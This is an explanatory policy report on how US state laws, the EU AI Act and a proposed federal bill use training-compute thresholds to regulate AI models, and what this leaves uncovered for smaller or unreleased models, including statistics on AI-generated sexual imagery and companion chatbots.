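# Regulating AI models below the frontier or never released: what monitoring would require and when it is justified

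## Which AI models must be reported on today, and which need not be?

Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) passed laws on the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models. These laws require developers to describe how they manage severe risks and to tell a public authority when something goes badly wrong. Most of the duties apply only to models that took a very large amount of computing power to train, and some begin only when a company releases a model to outside users. Models that took less computing power, and models that developers keep to themselves, therefore get much less official attention.

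### Training compute and the word "frontier"

A developer trains a model by adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, and its unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. For a language model, engineers often estimate it with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word), and D is the number of tokens in the training data.

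A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law presumes that a model needs extra oversight. The three main thresholds in these laws are 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, so the highest is a thousand times the lowest.

One advantage of compute is that a developer can calculate it before training. California's Senate Bill 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists factors for the state's Department of Technology to consider when it reviews the law's definitions each year, including whether a developer can tell before training that a model will count, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A count of operations meets the first two criteria well, but outsiders have more trouble checking it because many developers do not publish the figure.

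A "frontier model" usually means one of the most capable models of its time. The three state laws define it as a foundation model (a general model, trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training used more than 10^26 FLOP.

A model can be at or near the frontier in capability but far below the legal threshold, as DeepSeek's R1 was. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released R1, a reasoning model, in January 2025. It built R1 on V3, a model it had trained in 2024, with comparatively little further training. By the company's own figures, it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters in use for each token. The formula gives 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is roughly a thirtieth of the state threshold. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored about level with OpenAI's o1, then among the strongest models on sale, on several mathematics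 and coding tests.

A fixed compute threshold can also cover models that are no longer at the frontier. Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP today, according to the law firm note Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Most of those 200 will not be among the most capable models of 2030, but they will still legally be frontier models unless legislators change the threshold.

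### The three state laws

California's act has been in force since January 1, 2026, and the other two follow it closely. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. As first passed, it also had a cost test of more than $100 million in training compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version dropped that test and adopted California's definition. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315) takes effect on the same day as New York's, but its framework and audit duties don't apply until January 1, 2028. It passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

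All three acts define two classes of company. A frontier developer has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, or has started a training run intended to exceed that amount. The total includes compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model. For smaller companies, the report needs only to give the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any restrictions on use and a way to contact the developer. Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents, which the acts limit to a short list of severe events, such as death or injury caused by a loss of control of a model.

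Large frontier developers have heavier duties. They must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which sets out how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, secure unreleased models and respond to incidents. In their transparency reports, they must summarise their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state regular confidential summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use, meaning use of a model inside the company that made it.

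New York and Illinois also require a form of registration. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement on file. The rule applies before any release because it covers development. The statement must identify the company, its addresses, its main owners and its contact people, but neither act requires it to list the company's models. The state offices may ask for more information.

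Illinois goes furthest by requiring each large frontier developer, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as the first such mandate in the United States.

In all three acts, the duty to report incidents covers more developers than the fines for failing to report, which apply only to large frontier developers. A company with revenue of $400 million and a model above the threshold would have to report a critical safety incident, but the acts set no fine if it failed to do so.

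| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue test | Main duties | Deadline for incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above $500 million for the heavier duties | Transparency report at release; for large developers, a framework and internal-use summaries | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Above 10^26 FLOP | Same | As California, plus a disclosure statement every two years for large developers | 72 hours; 24 hours if the risk is imminent |
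| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027, some duties from 2028) | Above 10^26 FLOP | Same | As California, plus a yearly disclosure statement and a yearly outside audit for large developers | 72 hours; 24 hours if the risk is imminent |
| EU AI Act, upper tier | Above 10^25 FLOP, or by Commission decision | None | Notice to the Commission, model evaluation, risk reduction, security, incident reports, and the lower tier's duties | 2 to 15 days by type of harm, under the Code of Practice |
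| EU AI Act, lower tier | About 10^23 FLOP (indicative) | None | Technical documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training data | No duty to report |

California's legislators knowingly left out smaller models. In the act's findings, they wrote of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary. The state can revisit this in its yearly review of definitions, which begins by January 1, 2027. But the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature, and its instructions are to keep the definition of a frontier model limited to models at the frontier.

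California and Illinois currently encourage, but do not require, frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving their non-frontier foundation models. New York's reporting section has no such clause. Because the encouragement applies only to frontier developers, it does not cover a company whose models are all below the threshold.

### The European Union's two tiers

The EU's AI Act sets lower thresholds. Its basic category is the general-purpose AI model, which Article 3(63) defines as a model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide from the AI evaluation organisation METR, quotes the definition in full.

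"Significant generality" is hard to measure, so the European Commission set a numerical test in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July, two weeks before the duties began to apply. Under the guidelines, a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The Commission's earlier working paper had suggested 10^22 FLOP, according to a comparison by the law firm Orrick, *EU Commission* (2025).

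The test is only indicative. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model above the threshold may fall outside the category if it lacks generality, and a model below it may be included if it can do a wide range of tasks well. The guidelines are also not binding, although Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* notes that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

This lower tier already covers far more models than the state laws do. When the guidelines came out, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models with that much training compute and another 126 that might have it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Some of these may lack the right kinds of output, and the count doesn't show which are on sale in the EU. But only a handful of models are above 10^26 FLOP, so the count still gives an idea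 of how many developers a lower threshold can cover.

The duties at this level are light. Under Article 53 of the Act, a provider must keep technical documentation on the model and its testing, give information to companies that build products on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The AI Office, the Commission body responsible for these rules, receives the technical documentation only if it asks. The article does not require providers to report incidents or test for dangerous capabilities.

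Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the model's parameters, architecture and usage information need not keep the technical documentation or supply information to downstream companies. The copyright policy and the summary of training data are still required. The exemption does not apply to models in the upper tier. Many open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, therefore have no technical file that a regulator could request under Article 53.

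The guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* gives the indicative rule that a modifier becomes a provider in its own right if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, that would be about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. If the modifier cannot know or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for an upper-tier model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a small fraction of the original compute, so most companies that adapt a model will stay outside the rule, even if they remove the model's safeguards. The state laws have no such fraction and add the compute of later modifications to that of the original run, which leaves some doubt about whether they cover a small firm that fine-tunes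 another company's frontier model.

The upper tier covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this tier if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the state threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model exceeding 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will, so notice can be due before release. It must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out these duties in more detail. Kodama and Chen list its deadlines for reporting incidents: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the Code's safety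 chapter, while Meta declined and must show compliance by other means.

The Commission can also place a model in the upper tier even if it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Article 51 allows this on the Commission's own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The criteria, in Annex XIII, include the model's size and training data, its results on capability tests, and its reach, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. This is the clearest tool in current law for dealing with a smaller model that turns out to be dangerous. But the Commission has to learn about the model first, and providers of lower-tier models send it little information unless it asks.

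### The federal bill

No US federal statute imposes comparable duties. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required reports on training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on July 23, 2026. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), an article in the trade publication Broadband Breakfast, reports that the bill also covers only developers that train models above 10^26 FLOP.

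The bill would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. That power would cover unreleased frontier models but not smaller models.

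The clause on state law matters most for smaller models. In the original bill, Section 9(b) would have barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. If the bar applied to all AI developers, as Broadband Breakfast's description suggests, developers would have had no federal duty to report on smaller models, and states could not have created one. On November 19, 2026, Trahan released an outline that replaces the bar with "floor preemption", under which state laws that protect the public more than the federal act would survive. A state could then presumably extend incident reporting to smaller models.

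The change is far from settled. By the end of November Trahan had not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico reporting that Obernolte had not signed on to the new version and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Politico also reported that the new version would widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help to build new models. Bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 lapse, so the sponsors would probably have to introduce this one again in the next Congress.

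### Four groups of models

The table below sorts models into four groups by size and release. "Published" means available to people outside the organisation that made the model, and "above" and "below" refer to the threshold at the head of each column. For example, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is above the EU threshold but below California's.

| Group | US state laws (10^26 FLOP) | EU AI Act (10^25 FLOP) |
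|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold, published | Transparency report and incident reports; for large developers also a framework, registration in New York and Illinois, and audits in Illinois from 2028 | All upper-tier duties |
| Above the threshold, unpublished | Incident reports; for large developers also a framework, registration and internal-use summaries | Notice to the Commission if the developer plans to place the model on the market; outside the definition if it serves only research and development |
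| Below the threshold, published | No required reports; California and Illinois encourage frontier developers to report incidents | Above about 10^23 FLOP, documentation, copyright policy and data summary, with the open-source exemption; the Commission may move a model to the upper tier |
| Below the threshold, unpublished | No required reports; the same encouragement applies | No duties while the model serves only research and development |

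The state laws cover large unpublished models, but their revenue test leaves a gap. A company that releases nothing may have little revenue, even if investors have given it a lot to spend on computing. Unless its revenue and its affiliates' together exceed $500 million, it is not a large frontier developer and does not have to produce a framework, register or submit internal-use summaries. It must still report critical safety incidents, but it faces no fine if it doesn't. New York's act also applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so it may not cover a model that was developed elsewhere and has no outside users.

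The law treats the same small model differently depending on who made it. California's whistleblower rules are the main example. They protect employees of frontier developers who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, and their definition of catastrophic risk covers any foundation model, with no compute threshold. Such an employee at a company with one frontier model could therefore report a danger from a small, unpublished model and be protected from retaliation. Staff at a start-up that built the same model but had no frontier model would not have that protection under the act, and none of the four laws would require the start-up to tell a government that the model exists.

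## How long does a compute threshold keep catching the most capable models?

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. That is twice the EU's upper threshold. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months later and took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, less than a sixth as much and well below the threshold. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single number, DeepSeek-V3 still scores higher than GPT-4, at 133 against 126.

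A fixed threshold therefore eventually stops catching all the models with a given level of ability. It can still be a good way to find the models likely to gain a new ability first. People who argue about compute thresholds often consider only one of these two uses.

### Why regulators use training compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues in detail that compute is the best first filter now available. Developers can easily calculate it from the model's design or from records of hardware use. One Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 20,000 of them half a year. Developers know the total in advance, so a law can impose duties that apply during training, such as protecting the model against theft. A cloud provider can also check the figure without seeing the model's design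 or data.

Compute is harder to manipulate than a benchmark score. With a given training method, a developer that uses less compute gets a weaker model, but a developer could train a model to do badly on one test and keep the underlying skill.

A compute threshold also spares small developers, because reaching it is expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run costs about $70 million at 10^26 FLOP and $7 million at 10^25. They assume an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call optimistic, and they leave out the cost of staff and earlier experiments.

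Compute measures danger only indirectly. More compute lowers a model's prediction error, or loss. Lower loss usually makes a model more capable, and more capable models usually pose greater risk. Each of these relationships is imprecise, and Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. They would mainly use it to decide which developers must notify a regulator and test their models. They would then base the required safeguards on the test results.

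*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) gives a reason to accept a crude measure for registration rules. If such a rule covers a harmless model by mistake, the developer has to do some unnecessary paperwork. A rule restricting releases would need a careful weighing of drawbacks and benefits, because mistakes would have more serious consequences.

The other argument for a compute threshold is that testing the models above it may alert a regulator to a new dangerous ability before that ability is common. Transformer's 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* is about "anticipated" risks, which come from abilities that models lack today but may soon gain, such as giving an amateur substantial help with a biological weapon. The most capable language models have generally been those trained with the most compute, so such abilities will probably appear first in training runs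 larger than any before.

Some abilities have appeared abruptly as models grew. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, reports that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Critics reply that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right. This may not matter much to a regulator, who often needs to know whether a model can complete a task.

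The largest training run usually produces the most capable model, but there are exceptions. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, released a month later. GPT-5 scores 150 on the index and Grok 4 scores 147. Epoch AI labels both compute figures speculative, and the margins of error on the scores overlap. But if the compute figures are roughly right, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025 was below the threshold that the three US states have since adopted. Specialised biology models are another exception. According to Heim and Koessler, these models generally need about a hundredth of the compute that general-purpose models do and depend more on data quality.

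### How a capability spreads to models that used less compute

Compute costs money, so developers want to get the same results from less of it, whether or not a law gives them another reason. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, made this point in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024).

Better algorithms can improve a model without more compute, and researchers keep finding designs and training methods that let models learn more from each operation. Better data has a similar effect. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from an AI developer, lists removing duplicates and pruning the training data among the ways to do this.

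In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a more capable one. The smaller model gains skills that the larger one needed far more compute to acquire. Developers can also combine existing models. Ball described how the Japanese company Sakana AI used an automated search to merge open-weight models into one that outscored each of its components. This took very little compute because the company did not have to train anything from scratch, though Ball added that nobody yet knew how widely the method would work.

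Fine-tuning and other work after the main training run can make a model much more capable with little extra compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such work can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute as the main run. Heim and Koessler still expected that models improved this way would not catch up with models whose main run had used orders of magnitude more compute.

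DeepSeek's models suggest that this expectation was too cautious. Epoch AI estimates that the May 2025 version of R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, took about 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP in total, a fifth more than V3. It scores 142 on the index, nine points more than V3. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier, also scores 142, and Epoch AI estimates that it took 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, about eight times as much as R1. Part of R1's gain over V3 comes from extra compute when it is used, because R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers.

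### How quickly a capability falls below the threshold

Suppose that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of g each year. If the capability first took C₀ FLOP, the number of years until it takes only C₁ is:

t = log(C₀ / C₁) / log(g)

If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold a year, one that first took 10^26 FLOP will take 10^25 after about 2.1 years (log 10 / log 3). The table gives the results for three rates.

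| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP | Time from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |

These times assume that the capability first appears in a model exactly at the state threshold. If it first appears in a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, models with that capability will stay above the threshold about a year and a half longer at the threefold rate.

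The true rate is uncertain. Research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found that better algorithms for language models had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. This is the lowest estimate in the table, about 2.5-fold a year, but it predates reasoning models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year. That estimate covers the cost of running a model at a given level of performance, so it is only indirect evidence about training.

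Comparisons between individual models vary even more. DeepSeek-V3 used 6.4 times less training compute than GPT-4 had 21 months earlier, a fall of about 2.8-fold a year. V3 was also the better model, so the rate for equal performance was presumably higher. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 differ eightfold in training compute and are only three months apart. That difference does not give a meaningful yearly rate, because the two companies used different methods and Anthropic may not have been trying to minimise training compute. Comparisons between individual models also include the effects of distillation and fine-tuning, which estimates of algorithmic progress may leave out. The sixfold rate in the table therefore illustrates faster progress and is not an upper limit.

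Cheaper chips let more developers reach a given capability. Heim and Koessler cite research showing that the compute a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. At the threefold rate, a capability that cost $70 million at 10^26 FLOP would cost about $3.5 million 2.1 years later, because the developer would need a tenth of the compute and pay half as much per operation.

### How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones

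Epoch AI has measured how long the best open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed ones. This differs from comparing models above and below a threshold, but in practice the two comparisons are close. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for leading Chinese open-weight models include 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3.2, 5.8 × 10^24 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and 9.7 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. All three are below the EU's upper threshold, though a small error in the estimate could put DeepSeek-V4-Pro above it. Epoch AI gives no estimate for some newer models, such as Kimi K2.6.

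Epoch AI found that from January 1 to May 28, 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the leading model of any kind by an average of four months, slightly more than the three months it had found for January 2023 to October 2025. It measured the gap for each day by finding the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model.

The four-month figure depends on a generous definition of catching up. Epoch AI resampled the benchmark results and counted an open-weight model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. When it required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the gap grew to six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points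 a year since September 2024, according to a separate Epoch AI analysis, so a rise of 8 points takes about seven months. Six to eight months is therefore a better estimate of the time to a full match than four.

Models small enough for a home computer are further behind. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top gaming graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 at under $2,500, could run models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months before. A model fits on such a card because it has few parameters, but its developer may still have used a lot of compute by training it on a lot of data.

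The benchmarks behind these figures are mostly set problems in subjects such as science, mathematics and coding. They do not show whether a model can carry out a long project or help someone cause harm. A particular dangerous skill may also spread faster or slower than the average. Developers of open-weight models may tune them more heavily to public tests, and Epoch AI notes that these models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers have not seen. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong forum post, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a spatial reasoning test that uses photographs of furniture assembly.

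Counting unreleased models would make the lag even longer, because Epoch AI can score only models with enough public results, and leading companies do not always release their best ones. A regulator that could test the unreleased models would have more warning than the published lag suggests.

### Compute that a model uses after training

None of these thresholds count inference compute, which a model uses to answer its users. A model often does better with more of it, for example by reasoning for longer or by producing many answers and choosing the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed the EU's AI Act, President Biden's revoked order and the United Kingdom's emerging code of practice, and found no duty in any of them that depends on inference compute. The three state laws count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but also leave out the compute that a finished model uses.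 The recitals of the EU Act do count compute that a developer uses to generate synthetic training data, because that happens before release.

Ansari suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that uses much more inference compute. He offers this as a possibility, not a measured result. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra inference could make a model below a threshold as powerful as one above it, but notes that the gains level off. A GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times as much inference compute might be unable to use most of it well. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, add that of two models using equal inference compute, the one trained with more compute usually does better. The largest training runs should therefore still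 produce most of the leading models, as long as their developers use as much inference compute as others do.

Legislators could not easily close the gap by adding inference compute to the threshold. A language model needs roughly 2 × N operations to process or produce one token, where N is again the number of parameters in use. For DeepSeek-V3 that is 7.4 × 10^10. Having the model write a thousand answers of 10,000 tokens each and keeping the best one would take about 7.4 × 10^17 FLOP, less than a four-millionth of the compute used in training. Adding that to the total would make no practical difference, even if generating the extra answers greatly improved the result. Adding up every customer's use would give a very large number, but it would mostly measure how popular the model was, and the developer of an open-weight model could not calculate it.

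### Objections to a fixed threshold, and the reply

Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research lab, argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute thresholds in their current form are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She points out that none of the policies justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over another number, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. She also objects that nearly all models in use at the time were below the thresholds, although they already posed considerable risks.

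Her comparisons of models by number of parameters can't show how fast the need for compute is falling. She cites small models that outperform much larger ones, such as Cohere's Aya 23 8B, which beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. But a model with few parameters can still take a lot of compute if its developer trains it on enough data. By Epoch AI's estimates, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B took 8.2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice the 3.7 × 10^23 for BLOOM, which has about 25 times as many parameters. The DeepSeek examples support her conclusion better because they compare compute directly.

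Ball objects that legislators have no good way to maintain a threshold. If they raise it to keep up with the largest training runs, it will apply only to a few big companies, which already test their models, while smaller companies soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. If they leave it where it is, it will eventually cover much of the industry. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) supports the second point. Its median forecast is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with the number growing faster each year.

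By 2028, a fixed compute threshold may cover dozens of unremarkable models and miss a more capable one trained with less compute.

Defenders of thresholds accept most of this but reply that a regulator needs some way to choose which models to test. Transformer argues that if compute did not narrow the field, developers would have to run expensive tests on every new model, including thousands that foreseeably pose no danger, and many start-ups could not afford them. A threshold that misses some models may therefore be better than none, provided someone keeps it up to date.

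Arnold and Bernardo consider updating perhaps the most important part of such a law. They recommend regular reviews, an agency with enough expertise, and a clause stating the law's purpose, to limit how far the agency can extend the law. Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, whereas California's Department of Technology can only make recommendations to the legislature.

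Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one set at a percentile of the models released each year, and add several measures of performance to compute. A moving threshold would solve the problem of the growing number of models covered. But the rule would also stop covering older capabilities as newer models surpassed them, even if those capabilities were still dangerous.

### Finding a new capability and covering every model that has it

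A threshold meant to catch new capabilities has to rise with the largest training runs. Heim and Koessler report that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. If the threshold is meant to keep covering one particular capability, it has to fall as developers learn to reach that capability with less compute. The table starts both thresholds at 10^26 FLOP and assumes that the growth in training compute continues and that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year.

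| Years from now | Threshold that follows the largest runs | Threshold that follows one capability | Ratio between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 12 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 144 |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^24 | About 1,700 |

A single compute threshold cannot serve both purposes for long. After one year, the thresholds that the two purposes require are already further apart than those of the EU and California are today.

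The rising threshold is more practical. It covers a few rich companies, and a regulator can apply it before anyone knows what the next dangerous capability will be. California's law has the same aim, since it requires that the definition of a frontier model continue to cover only models at the frontier. Transformer defends thresholds only as a way to cover frontier models and leaves open how to deal with a capability once it has spread.

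The falling threshold covers more developers every year, and they are on average smaller and poorer. Setting it would also require an estimate of how much compute the dangerous capability took when it first appeared. After three years at the rates in the table, the threshold would apply to any model as large as DeepSeek-V3.2, but would still miss models that acquired the capability through distillation with much less compute. Heim and Koessler add that the threshold may not need to fall so fast. A given capability becomes less dangerous if defences improve, for example because companies use the same models to find and repair weaknesses in their software.

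A threshold that follows the largest training runs gives a regulator early warning, and the lag of open-weight models shows roughly how early. If a dangerous capability spreads at the average speed, people will be able to download a model that has it six to eight months after the first closed model with it is released. The warning would be longer if the regulator learned of the capability before that release. The regulator still would not learn from the threshold who had built the later models or what those developers were doing with them.

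## What harm can models below the threshold do?

People already use image generators trained with little compute to make fake sexual images, including images of children. In tests, language models below the EU's upper threshold have recognised serious software flaws and completed parts of a simulated cyberattack. The evidence on biological weapons is weaker, and most of it doesn't separate small models from large ones.

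### Marginal risk and the evidence for it

A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with other models and tools. If fraudsters would steal $100 million a year without a certain model and $110 million with it, its marginal risk is $10 million a year, even if they use it in every theft.

A model's marginal risk depends on what it is compared with. An open-weight model that only matches a closed model already on sale gives nobody a new ability. It may still add risk, because the closed model's developer can watch for misuse and block accounts, while anyone can run the open-weight model in private. Once people can download one such model, a second equally capable one adds very little risk. A regulator who judges models one at a time could therefore find a small marginal risk in each and overlook a large total.

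Evidence about smaller models comes in three forms. Police forces, charities and helplines record harm that has happened. Researchers test what a model can do, usually in conditions easier than real life. Others extrapolate from a trend or simulation, using assumptions about how criminals would behave. None of these measures marginal risk directly. Records of harm rarely identify the model involved, and they can't show what the offender would have done without it.

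Researchers usually call a model small if it has few parameters, while the laws set their thresholds by training compute. Models with few parameters usually fall below the threshold too. A model with 30 billion parameters would need about 56 trillion tokens of training data to reach 10^25 FLOP (by the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D), nearly four times what DeepSeek used for V3. But a model can have hundreds of billions of parameters and still be below the threshold, as V3 and R1 are.

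### Sexual imagery

Image generators need much less training compute than leading language models. In mid-2025, Epoch AI searched for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and found no dedicated image generators. The developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 reported using less than 10^23 FLOP to train it, below even the EU's lower threshold.

An early case involving a very small model was DeepNude, an app released in 2019 that turned photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, traces the app to a variant of pix2pix, an image model light enough to run on ordinary hardware. People downloaded the app more than 95,000 times in its first week. Its original code repository then closed, but copies appeared elsewhere and some are still in use.

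The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos for 2025, 14% more than in 2024. According to Jacques (2026), in *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*, 3,443 of these were videos. Analysts placed 65% of the videos in the most severe category under UK law, compared with 43% of videos made without AI.

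Reports from children themselves are rising faster. The IWF and the counselling service Childline run a helpline called Report Remove, which helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken down. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) found more confirmed cases of faked or altered imagery in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) gives the figures as 420 and 397 reports respectively, so the monthly rate roughly doubled. Some of the rise may be because more children know about the helpline, and CADE cautions that the figures include images altered with ordinary editing software.

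These counts do not show which models the offenders used. The still images probably came from models below the EU's upper threshold of 10^25 FLOP, since Epoch AI found no dedicated image generator above it. But some general chatbots can also make images, and a few of them are above the threshold. The inference is weaker for video, because Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3 probably exceed the threshold, but that most other leading video generators do not.

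The marginal risk is fairly clear even without a figure for it. People could already fake such images by hand, but it took skill and time. A classmate with no skill can now do it in moments. IWF's *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026), on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, calls for independent auditing at every stage of a model's development, before and after launch. A compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP would exempt nearly all image generators from such auditing.

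### Companion chatbots

A companion chatbot plays the part of a friend or partner. Common Sense Media, a US non-profit, surveyed about 1,000 American teenagers in 2025 and found that 72% had tried one and about half used one regularly. Several families have sued chatbot companies, including Character.AI and OpenAI, after a child's suicide.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so that is over a million people. The estimate doesn't measure how many of them the chatbot harmed or helped.

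One of the best-known lawsuits against OpenAI, filed in August 2025, concerns GPT-4o, which was one of the most widely used chatbots in the world. Epoch AI estimates that the model took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. That is nearly four times the EU's upper threshold but well under half the threshold in the three state laws, including California's.

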